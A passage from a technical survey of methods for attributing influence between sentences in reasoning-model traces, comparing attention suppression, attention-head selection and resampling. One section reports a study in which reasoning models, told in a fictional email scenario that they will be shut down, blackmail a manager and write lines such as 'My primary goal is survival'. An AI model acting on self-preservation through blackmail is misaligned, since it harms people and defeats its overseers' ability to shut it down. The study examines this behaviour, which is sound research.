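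One informal follow-up removed receiver heads from both distilled models and measured counterfactual importance instead of accuracy. Counterfactual importance is how much the answers change when the model replaces a sentence with a different one and continues from there. The importance of planning sentences roughly doubled, while that of calculations fell. When the follow-up removed random heads instead, importance fell to about zero for every type of sentence except planning, where it also rose, so the rise for planning sentences is not specific to receiver heads. The follow-up covered a single problem with 12 rollouts, so one changed answer would shift the accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the results are best treated as a suggestion for a larger study.

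### Cutting edges in a few chosen heads

Edge knockout can test a head's role more directly. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* is a good example because it compares edges within the same heads as well as different heads. Its test questions ask, for instance, who should present Feng Shui at a festival: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American, or (c) either. The researchers measure how strongly a model prefers the neutral answer:

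$$S=\ln\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}$$

The study compares each question with a version in which an unrelated identity replaces the related one. It uses 847 such pairs. If the model gives the neutral answer a probability of 80% in the original and 95% in the altered version, S is 1.39 and 2.94, respectively. The difference of −1.56 measures how much the link between the identity and the item affects the answer.

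To find candidate heads, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two versions by how much each head attended from the identities to the item. They kept the two or three heads per model that the classifier used most consistently, all in layers 7 to 16. They then cut the edges from the related identity to the item in these heads only. As a control, they cut the edges from the unrelated identity to the same item in the same heads. The table shows how the size of the effect changed.

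| Model | Related identity's edges cut | Unrelated identity's edges cut | Related identity's edges cut in the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | −13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | −14.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −17.4% |

The first two columns of figures are for model versions trained to follow instructions. The last column is for the same heads in the versions without that training. The heads still mattered in those versions, although the effect itself was far smaller.

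The control edges make this convincing. Cutting the unrelated identity's edges slightly strengthened the effect, whereas it should have weakened it if the heads were merely fragile or if redirected attention caused the change. The researchers also cut the related identity's edges in random sets of heads from the same layers, drawing 100 sets for each of the four instruction-tuned models. The average change was close to zero, and none of the 400 sets produced as large a change as the chosen heads.

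That second control is weaker than it looks because most random heads probably put little attention on the edges from identities to items, whereas the chosen heads stood out because of how they attended along them. Cutting those edges in most random heads would therefore change little, regardless of what the heads do. Random heads with similar attention on the same edges would be a fairer comparison.

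The researchers also varied the strength of the edges in steps. With o_KO as the head's output after the cut, they used:

$$o_{\text{scaled}}=o_{\text{KO}}+\alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}}-o_{\text{KO}})$$

An α of 0 cuts the edges fully, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 2 doubles their contribution. In most of the models, the effect grew steadily with α, at least up to moderate values. In both versions of Llama, the effect dropped substantially at α = 3, which suggests that amplification had pushed the model into an unusual state. In the answers that the instruction-tuned models wrote, the full cut lowered the share of cultural questions answered with the related identity by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points and hardly affected neutral questions.

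Even such a precise cut doesn't fully show what the heads do. When the researchers asked only which identity goes with an item, the same cut weakened the effect of the related identity by 31.1% in Llama, about twice as much as in the decision task, but by only 4.8% in Gemma. The heads may therefore help retrieve the association, help apply it to a decision, or both. The researchers also acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because they chose the heads for distinguishing the two versions of a question and then tested them on that distinction. They regard the 9% to 23% reductions as a lower bound, since later layers can compensate for the cut and the selection misses heads that spread their attention widely but still contribute a strong signal.

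The same design would suit receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues suppressed attention to sentences in all heads and removed receiver heads entirely, but neither experiment isolates the information these heads take from a broadcasting sentence. A researcher could hide the sentence only from the receiver heads, then only from the same number of other heads that attend to it just as much. If receiver heads carry the sentence's influence, hiding it from them should change later predictions more. The cultural study could average over 847 pairs, but a link between two sentences in a reasoning trace occurs only once, so researchers would need to collect comparable links from many traces to tell a real difference from chance.

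### Learning which heads predict influence

Kurtosis selects heads without any information about what happens when a sentence disappears. AT2, the method that learns a coefficient for each head from random ablations, uses this information directly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a source s for a given target as:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here, a is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the target's, and θ is the head's learned coefficient. Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and another has 0.1. A source that gets 0.05 of the first head's attention and 0.5 of the second's scores 0.15, while one that gets 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.41. Averaging the two heads equally would reverse the ranking.

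To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and masked attention to a random half of the earlier tokens in every layer and head, 32 times per example. This took about 64,000 forward passes. They chose the coefficients that made the predicted effects correlate best with the actual changes in the log odds of the target. With the coefficients learned, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights.

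AT2 was tested on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and other models. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another compared predicted and actual effects over many random ablations. AT2 did better than gradients and better than averaging attention over all heads, even when its training examples came from a different kind of task. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about influence, but a plain average can obscure it by including heads whose attention has little to do with what the model uses.

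A head can have a large coefficient without carrying the influence, because the training ablations hid tokens from all heads at once and didn't measure each head's contribution. If two heads always attend to the same tokens and only one affects the output, AT2 can assign a large coefficient to either. The coefficients are most useful for choosing heads whose edges are worth cutting. They could also test the idea behind receiver heads. If concentrated attention signals influence, heads with high kurtosis should tend to get large coefficients when the training data consists of reasoning traces.

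A method's scores and coefficients both depend on how it handles the length of a source. AT2 sums the attention over a source's tokens, which favours long sentences, while the receiver-head method averages it, which favours short sentences with one heavily attended token. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also averages. It predicts which regions of an image a model used for a stretch of its reasoning from one attention value per head, or 1,152 values for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It trains only on cases where the model reached the right answer. This is risky for finding where a trace went wrong, because heads that track influence in successful reasoning may not do so when the reasoning fails.

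## Comparison with black-box counterfactual importance

Resampling changes only the text of a trace, so it avoids the unusual internal states that attention suppression may cause. Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to the same 20 traces and measured how closely the results agreed.

### Resampling step by step

Bogdan and colleagues measure the counterfactual importance of a sentence, which is its effect on the final answer, in four steps:

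1. They cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation, or rollout, begins with a newly written sentence in place of the original.
2. They cut the trace just after the sentence and generate another 100 rollouts.
3. From the first set, they keep only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. They compute the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

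If S is the original sentence, T its replacement, A the answer with the original and A′ the answer with a replacement, the score is:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose that with the sentence in place, 80 of 100 rollouts end in "19" and 20 in "20". Without it, 50 of the 100 rollouts begin with a sentence that means something else, and 15 of those 50 end in "19". The distributions over "19" and "20" are then (0.3, 0.7) without the sentence and (0.8, 0.2) with it, and the importance is 0.58 nats.

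The filter in the third step greatly affects the score. In this example, the other 50 rollouts begin with roughly the same sentence as the original, so they should reach "19" about 80% of the time. Including them would raise the share of "19" answers without the original sentence from 30% to 55% and lower the score to 0.16. When similar replacements lead to the same answers as the original, as they do here, including them can only lower the score. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to write again.

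The researchers use a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 for vectors that point the same way) is below 0.8. They chose this threshold because it is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of how different they really are. An embedding model may also give "that gives 19 bits" and "that gives 20 bits" nearly the same vector, although the difference could change the answer.

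Some sentences have few usable replacements. The model often writes something different in place of a plan or an expression of doubt, but it tends to repeat a calculation because the preceding text largely determines it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

Small samples also push the score upwards. Two random samples rarely match exactly, and KL divergence can't be negative, so even a sentence with no effect gets a positive score on average. With K possible answers and samples of n and m rollouts, the expected score for such a sentence is roughly:

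$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

For three possible answers, this is 0.03 nats with samples of 50 and 100, but 0.11 with samples of 10 and 100. If an answer appears after a replacement but never in the 100 rollouts with the original sentence, the score is infinite unless the code adds a small constant to each count.

In both R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and calculations. The upward bias doesn't explain this result, since it should be strongest for calculations, which have the fewest usable replacements.

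### From one sentence to another

To compare resampling with an influence matrix, the researchers need a score for each pair of sentences. They use the same rollouts, but look for a later sentence instead of the final answer:

$$\text{importance}(S_i\to S_j)=P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid S_i)-P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)$$

A sentence "appears" if a sentence anywhere in the rollout has a similarity to it above 0.8. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means the earlier sentence makes the later one more likely, and a negative score means it makes the later one less likely.

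The trace about the page numbers of a 488-page book contains examples of both. Sentence 12, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Sentence 39 adds up the 4s and gets 187. It lowers the probability of sentence 83, in which the model goes back to check the hundreds place for 4s, by 0.22. Perhaps a clearly stated total makes another check seem less necessary, although in this trace the model checked anyway.

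With 100 rollouts that contain the original sentence and 50 usable ones without it, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.09 if the later sentence appears half the time, and about 0.05 if it appears 10% of the time. An effect of 0.39 is therefore well beyond chance. The effect of −0.22 is at least 2.5 standard errors from zero, which would be convincing if the pair had been chosen in advance, but the matrix of 32 sentences has 496 pairs, and five or six of them would be that far from zero by chance. The weakest score in the horizontal band for sentence 32 of the same trace, 0.06, could easily be noise.

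The formula compares the original sentence only with replacements that differ in meaning, but the published pseudocode uses all the rollouts from before the sentence and doesn't mention this filter. Anyone reimplementing the score should check that the filter is included. If half the replacements repeat the original's meaning and have the same effect, leaving it out halves the score.

### Why not just ask for an answer early?

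Earlier studies often measured a step's importance by interrupting the model, and Bogdan and colleagues tried this too. After each sentence, they added a phrase that makes the model state its final answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it.

Calculations have the largest forced-answer importance, whereas plans and doubts have the largest counterfactual importance. Forced-answer importance is based on the answer the model can give from the text so far when interrupted, so a calculation that produces the answer gets a high score even if the model was certain to do that calculation anyway. Counterfactual importance is based on letting the model continue, which shows where the reasoning is heading.

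Sentence 13 of the trace about binary digits, which proposes converting the number to decimal, shows the difference. When the model continues freely, its expected accuracy declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rises sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer misses this rise, as one would expect, because sentence 13 contains no result. A model that must answer at that point has only the wrong estimate of 20 bits to go on, since the conversion that leads to 19 comes later.

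The researchers list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to a correct answer. One proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the other proposed converting it "step by step". The three that led to a wrong answer include "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110", which shows the crucial leading zero explicitly. Each example is a single rollout, so the list doesn't show how reliably each sentence leads to a correct or wrong answer.

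### How closely the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten problems from the MATH dataset that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and left out sentences after the point where about 98% or more of the rollouts gave the same answer. They then computed the rank correlation between each trace's suppression matrix and its resampling matrix.

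The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). The comparison was not repeated with R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The researchers call these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. But the agreement is weak for individual links. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a correlation of 0.20 means that the methods put two randomly chosen pairs of sentences in the same order 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.34, they agree 62% of the time.

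It is also somewhat unclear which suppression score produced these figures. The paper describes averaging the logarithms of the token divergences, but Wei and colleagues report that the released code doesn't take logarithms. The two averages can rank pairs of sentences quite differently, as the example of one decisive token showed.

The evidence that black-box and white-box methods converge is stronger for types of sentence than for individual sentences. Plans and expressions of uncertainty stand out both in resampling and in the attention they get from receiver heads. Within a single trace, the correlations between the methods are too low for one to replace the other. However, in slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Macar and colleagues list convergence on the same sentences among their main takeaways.

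### What could lower the correlation

Suppression estimates direct effects and resampling estimates total effects, so their results would differ even if both methods were perfect. The results should differ most for sentences that are far apart, because more text between them can carry indirect influence. The higher correlation for nearby sentences is consistent with this explanation.

Sampling noise lowers the correlation further. The reliability of a score is the correlation between two independent measurements of it. If the two methods have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation without noise would be about:

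$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}\approx\frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1r_2}}=\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.9}}\approx 0.30$$

The reliabilities of 0.5 for resampling and 0.9 for suppression are assumptions. Suppression gives the same result every time apart from rounding, but a reliability of 0.9 rather than 1 allows for arbitrary choices such as where to split sentences. Under the same assumptions, the correlation of 0.34 for nearby pairs becomes 0.51.

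Noise could explain most of the disagreement only if the resampling scores were almost pure noise. Their reliability would have to be about 0.07 for a true correlation of 0.8 to shrink to 0.20. A researcher could measure the reliability directly by splitting the rollouts at each position in half, computing a matrix from each half, and correlating the two matrices.

Suppression scores also have no sign, so a sentence that strongly inhibits a later one gets a high suppression score but a strongly negative resampling score. The table shows five invented pairs.

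| Pair | Rank by suppression (5 = strongest) | Resampling score | Rank with sign | Rank without sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | +0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | −0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | +0.10 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | +0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |

The methods give each link the same strength, but the correlation is only 0.4 if the resampling scores keep their signs. Bogdan and colleagues used absolute values when they compared resampling with receiver heads, but they don't specify in the June 2025 version whether they did the same when they compared it with suppression.

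Taking absolute values also turns noise into apparent influence. If a pair has no real link and the standard error is 0.09, the average absolute score is still about 0.07. A better comparison would correlate the signed resampling scores with the change in the written tokens' log probability under suppression, which is also signed.

### What could create a correlation by itself

Suppression scores decline with the distance between sentences, and resampling scores probably do too. That shared decline would produce a positive correlation even if the two methods didn't identify the same dependencies between sentences.

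The decline doesn't have to be very strong. If each score has a correlation of −0.45 with distance, this alone produces a correlation between them of about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20. The partial correlation removes the part that distance explains:

$$\rho_{xy\cdot d}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xd}\,\rho_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xd}^2)(1-\rho_{yd}^2)}}$$

Here x and y are the two scores and d is the distance. If both scores correlate with distance at −0.3, the observed correlation of 0.20 falls to 0.12.

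Looking only at pairs fewer than five sentences apart reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The decline may be steepest over those distances, since a sentence usually depends most on the one just before it. The rise from 0.20 to 0.34 could therefore mean that suppression and resampling agree better about direct effects, or that distance matters more among nearby sentences.

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could shuffle the scores in one matrix among pairs at the same distance, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. Shuffling preserves the decline with distance but removes any agreement between the matrices about particular pairs. If the real correlation is no higher than the shuffled ones, distance explains all of it. A stricter version would shuffle only among pairs that also have similar positions in the trace or similar sentence lengths.

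The confidence intervals show that the correlation would probably be positive in other traces of this kind, but that would also be true if distance caused it. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because the 20 traces come in pairs that share a problem.

Without such a test, the published correlations could reflect real but modest agreement, or little agreement beyond what the distance between sentences explains. They also don't confirm any single link, such as 12→66 in the trace about binary digits. Confirming one would require its resampling score and the standard error of that score.

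### A comparison with removing sentences

Wei and colleagues tested suppression scores without resampling. They distinguish causal effects on the distribution of possible traces, which require resampling to measure, from "local" effects within one trace. Their method, AttriCoT, measures local effects. It removes each unit of the prompt or trace in turn, records how much the average log probability of each later unit falls, and fits a linear model to the results. It needs access to the model's output probabilities but not to its attention code.

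Each method ranked the units that precede a given unit. The highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, were then removed to measure how far the log probability of the given unit fell. A better ranking produces a larger and earlier fall, and therefore a larger area under the curve of the fall against the share of units removed. The table gives the average areas for GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The last row is the best result from asking a language model to read the units and rank them.

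| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Suppression, without logarithms | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Suppression, with logarithms | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Suppression did much better than the prompted rankings in every model, so it identifies dependencies that aren't obvious from reading the text. Leaving out the logarithms also helped in all four models, and by a wide margin in Qwen3-8B. This is a good reason to try a plain mean of the token divergences before settling on log averaging. On four other datasets, covering harder mathematics, general knowledge, science and logic puzzles, AttriCoT again beat suppression without logarithms in all but one comparison.

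The test favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. KL divergence also ranks units highly if they made the given text less likely, and removing those units raises the text's log probability. The smaller areas for suppression therefore don't show that it is worse at detecting influence, whether positive or negative. Since removing a sentence is similar to suppressing it, a good result on this test is also no evidence that suppression predicts what the model would write if the sentence had been different.

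### Cost

The cost of the two methods differs greatly. The table gives estimates for an average trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

| | Attention suppression | Resampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1 baseline pass and 143 suppressed passes | 100 rollouts at each of 144 positions |
| Tokens per run | 4,208 | 2,104 on average |
| Total | About 0.6 million tokens processed | About 30 million tokens generated |

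The resampling estimate assumes that a new rollout is on average as long as the part of the original trace it replaces, which is half the trace for an average position. It also assumes that the researcher uses each set of rollouts twice. For example, the rollouts that start between sentences 12 and 13 serve as both the runs with sentence 12 and the runs without sentence 13. Generating separate sets would double the total. Both estimates exclude prompt tokens.

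Resampling uses 50 times as many tokens as suppression, and the difference in time can be larger, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one after another. The gap in time narrows if many rollouts run in parallel or if suppression needs slower attention code. Hiding a sentence changes nothing before or within it, so suppression can reuse stored keys and values for that part of the text and recompute only the rest. This roughly halves its total, to about 0.3 million tokens.

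The sentence-to-sentence version of resampling also requires running an embedding model on every sentence in the rollouts. A single trace has 14,400 rollouts of about 72 sentences each, or around a million sentences in total.

Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation resampling needs as its main limitation, and consider it better suited to analysing traces afterwards than to monitoring a model while it runs. In a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, they spread the resampling over many traces, generating 500 for each version of a résumé but resampling only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. One frequent remark, that the question is only whether to interview the applicant, raised the rate of positive decisions in all eight résumés, by about 1 to 7.5 percentage points. Averaging in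 this way gives a good estimate of what a type of sentence usually does, but it can't show what one particular sentence did in one trace.

### When removed content comes back

*Thought Branches* (Macar et al., ICLR 2026) addresses a weakness of ordinary resampling. If resampling removes a plan at sentence 10 but the model writes the same plan at sentence 12, the final answer may not change, and the plan will seem unimportant.

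The resilience measure counts how many times a sentence's content reappears after the sentence is removed. The procedure resamples the trace from the sentence's position and finds the new sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity exceeds the median, it adds one to the count and resamples from the new sentence's position. It stops when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds. Counterfactual++ importance compares answers using only rollouts in which the content never reappears.

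The researchers applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system handling a company's email learns that it will be shut down, and that the manager responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all types of sentence, but the stricter measures differed between types. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, much lower than that of plans.

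Some of the difference may come from how counterfactual++ importance selects its rollouts, because whether a plan to blackmail comes back depends on everything the model writes after the removal. Rollouts without such a plan will nearly always end without blackmail, since a model rarely carries out a plan it never writes down. The score for plans would then be high almost by definition. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival. The researchers describe this low score as suggestive, since the written text may not reflect everything happening inside the model.

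Attention suppression has a similar problem when the trace already restates the sentence. Hiding the sentence and all its restatements together corresponds to keeping only rollouts in which the content does not reappear.

### Replacements that the model would write itself

In many studies of written reasoning, researchers write a sentence and insert it into the trace. Macar and colleagues compared sentences sampled from the model at the insertion point with handwritten sentences, sentences from another model, and sentences from the same model's other traces. To get a sampled sentence that expresses doubt, for example, they generated many continuations and chose those closest in meaning to doubt.

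In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the sampled sentences affected the outcome much more than the foreign sentences did. Some types of sampled sentence reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the effects of the foreign sentences clustered near zero. Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign text triggers error correction, so the model ignores it or soon overwrites it.

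The immediate effects on the text are more mixed. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
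| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of sentence changed the model's plan about equally often. In mathematics, the model ignored sampled sentences more often than the other kinds, and handwritten sentences changed its plan most often. Sampled sentences still had a slightly higher average effect in mathematics than the others (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.49 to 3.59). The advantage of sampled text therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, and it is least clear in mathematics, where Bogdan and colleagues tested suppression.

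Sampled sentences may also work better because they fit the context more closely. "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. The researchers partly addressed this by having an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's log probabilities, but these were still less effective than sampled ones. A more direct test would match foreign and sampled sentences for how specifically they refer to the preceding text.

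Suppression also imposes an attention pattern that the model would never produce by itself, so it may underestimate or distort influence as foreign sentences do. But *Thought Branches* doesn't show how large this problem is when the text stays fixed, because its experiments changed only the text and let the model continue.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Neither method works well if the influence comes from many small contributions. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 questions for which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

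They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept only the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the trace to see where the bias entered. The share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A sentence-by-sentence analysis would have given each step a low score even though the trace as a whole had a large effect. Copying longer and longer parts of a trace into a prompt without the hint detects this kind of influence. A corresponding test for suppression would hide longer and longer stretches of text instead of one sentence at a time.

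### Suppressing attention while the model writes

One can also combine the methods by hiding part of the text and letting the model continue without it. Dalton did this with addition problems that the Olmo-3 checkpoints had solved correctly. Each checkpoint continued from the same partly written solution while the suppression stayed in place. He then counted how often the answer digit changed in the column that the hidden text was about.

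Hiding the step in which the model adds a carried 1 did little more damage than hiding a random piece of text. The step before it often mentions the carry too, so the model could still get the information from there. When Dalton hid both steps, the last checkpoint changed the digit significantly more often than when he hid random pairs. In that checkpoint, steps that mention carries also had high influence scores on fixed text, so a high score for a single step didn't mean the model needed that step to continue correctly.

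This combined method measures a change in what the model writes, which is easier to interpret than a divergence, and it doesn't require a replacement sentence. But it still has the disadvantages of suppression, since part of the text stays hidden the whole time the model is writing. Hiding both steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the effect can't come only from the loss of the carry.

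### Choosing a method

Resampling is better for testing whether the outcome would have been different. To find out whether a model would still have reached the right answer without a certain plan, the researcher has to have the model continue the trace without it. Resampling also works without access to the model's weights, as long as the researcher can supply a partly written trace for the model to continue.

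Attention suppression is better than resampling for finding which earlier sentence the model used at a particular point in an existing trace, such as the source of a wrong number. It is also more practical for routine calculations. If the model writes the same sum in 95 of 100 rollouts, resampling yields only five different replacements, but suppression can hide the sum as easily as any other sentence. Suppression is also more practical near the end of a trace, where the answer no longer changes whatever the model writes, but later sentences still depend on earlier ones.

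For a long trace, a researcher can compute the whole influence matrix by suppression and then resample only at selected sentences. Resampling at ten sentences in an average trace takes 20 sets of 100 rollouts, or about 4.2 million tokens, one seventh of the number needed to resample at every sentence. Selecting only sentences with high suppression scores would leave out sentences like number 13 in the trace about binary digits, which changed the outcome mainly through the text that followed. Adding some plans, changes of direction and randomly chosen sentences would show how often suppression misses such cases.

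## Tests against known dependencies

To find out how often a high suppression score is correct, a researcher needs texts whose dependencies are known in advance. The weak agreement between suppression and resampling doesn't establish which links are real, because both measures are uncertain and both may be biased towards sentences that are close together. The removal test by Wei and colleagues doesn't establish this either, because removing text is itself an uncertain guide to what the model used.

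### Where the correct answers can come from

Researchers call the correct answers for such a test the ground truth. The table lists three ways to get it, starting with the most reliable.

| Source of the links | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | A sentence gives R a random value, and one later sentence needs it | The text is artificial |
| A formal proof or program | Line 5 of a program uses a variable from line 2 | The model may get the same result in another way |
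| Labels from a person or a model | An annotator marks sentence 43 as using sentence 41 | The labels show how a reader understands the text |

A proof shows exactly which earlier lines each line uses, but reasoning models mostly write ordinary prose. Saparov and He (2023) dealt with this by generating questions from first-order logic, a formal language, so that they could convert a model's written answers into symbolic proofs, as Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*.

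Labels are the easiest point of comparison to get for natural traces, and Bogdan and colleagues already had lists from GPT-4o of which sentences depend on which. The June 2025 version of their paper doesn't compare suppression scores with these labels. The comparison would need no new runs of the reasoning model, since the labels and the influence matrices cover the same 20 traces.

The labels would be a poor standard, though. GPT-4o's instructions were to be "precise and conservative" and also "as comprehensive as possible". The prompt specifies direct dependencies, but one of its examples includes an indirect one. Sentence 13 uses sentence 11, which uses sentence 7, and the example lists both 11 and 7 as sources of 13. Suppression is meant to leave out indirect links like the one from 7 to 13. The sample output also lists sentence 32 as depending on itself.

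Human annotators can be much more consistent. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry into about 2,100 steps, most of them sentences. Two people independently labelled each trace, marking which steps were connected and choosing one of 14 relations for each connection, such as a premise and its result or a plan and its execution. Krippendorff's alpha for the connections and relations was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

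They then used language models to label 1,260 more traces, with less reliable results. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model at labelling links, had an F1 score of 0.65 against the human labels. F1 combines the share of the model's links that are right with the share of the true links that it finds. A link counts as wrong if its relation is mislabelled, so the model's score for finding links alone may be higher. When the researchers corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand, the original labels scored 0.87 against the corrected ones. But people who start from a model's labels may leave doubtful ones in place, so 0.65 is probably the safer figure to rely on.

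Labels are also more useful if they distinguish the main source from the others. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing AI agents' behaviour to its causes, scores methods separately on finding the root cause and on finding the other contributing components. A suppression score could do well on the first task and badly on the second, for example if it found the sentence with the crucial number but missed the plan that called for the calculation.

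### A logical dependency is not always one the model uses

Even perfect labels may not match what the model relies on. In the trace about binary digits, sentence 37 reads "I know that 2¹⁸ = 262,144", and sentence 61 checks the same fact, so an annotator could reasonably mark 61 as depending on 37. But nothing before sentence 37 mentions 2¹⁸, so the model must have recalled or calculated the value there, and it could do the same in sentence 61. If hiding sentence 37 barely changed the prediction of sentence 61, the low score would be correct for the model but would count as an error against the label.

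Arithmetic causes the same problem. If one sentence gives 6 × 16 = 96 and a later one uses the 96, the model can easily redo the multiplication instead of using the earlier result. *ReasoningFlow* and similar datasets show which statements in the text follow from which, but a model can also produce the next sentence by recalling facts or doing the arithmetic itself.

The surrounding text can also supply a missing step. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers changed or deleted single steps and left the rest of the chain intact. They attribute their negative results to redundancy, since the model could still recover the correct answer from other steps. A natural trace therefore has few links that a researcher can be sure the model needed.

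Random values can create known dependencies between sentences. For example, a program might draw the number 955 at random and insert a sentence stating that R is 955. The model can't get this value from training or general knowledge, so if no other sentence reveals it, the model needs that sentence to predict a result that depends on R.

### A test with planted links

Suppose a program writes texts like this one:

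1. K is 417.
2. M is 862.
3. R is K plus 538, which is 955.
4. P is 305.
5. T is M minus 614, which is 248.
6. V is R minus 281, which is 674.
7. W is T plus 283, which is 531.

The text contains two chains of calculations and a distractor, P, that no calculation uses. The true links are 1→3, 2→5, 3→6 and 5→7. The four calculations have 17 possible links to earlier sentences, so the other 13 are false. A real test would use several hundred program-written texts of perhaps 30 sentences each.

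The program draws every value independently from 100 to 999, then chooses the number to add or subtract to make the arithmetic correct. If R were only K plus 5, a model that couldn't read sentence 3 might still guess that V was near K. Because the values are independent, knowing 417 doesn't help the model guess 955.

When the researcher hides sentence 3, the model can still read "V is R minus 281". Since V has at least three digits, R could be any number from 381 to 999, which leaves 619 equally likely values for V. Suppose the intact model is certain of the right value, and let q(x) be the probability it gives to the value x when sentence 3 is hidden. The KL divergences over the tokens of the value then add up to −ln q(x). With N equally likely values, the average can't be lower than:

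$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}-\ln q(x)\;\ge\;\ln N$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model gives all N values the same probability, and for N = 619 this minimum is 6.43 nats. A single lucky guess can score lower, but if the average over many such texts is well below the minimum, either the mask isn't working or the text reveals the number somewhere else.

Hiding sentence 2, by contrast, shouldn't change the prediction of 674. If it does, the change comes from disruption or redirected attention, and the size of the false links shows how large these effects are in this kind of text.

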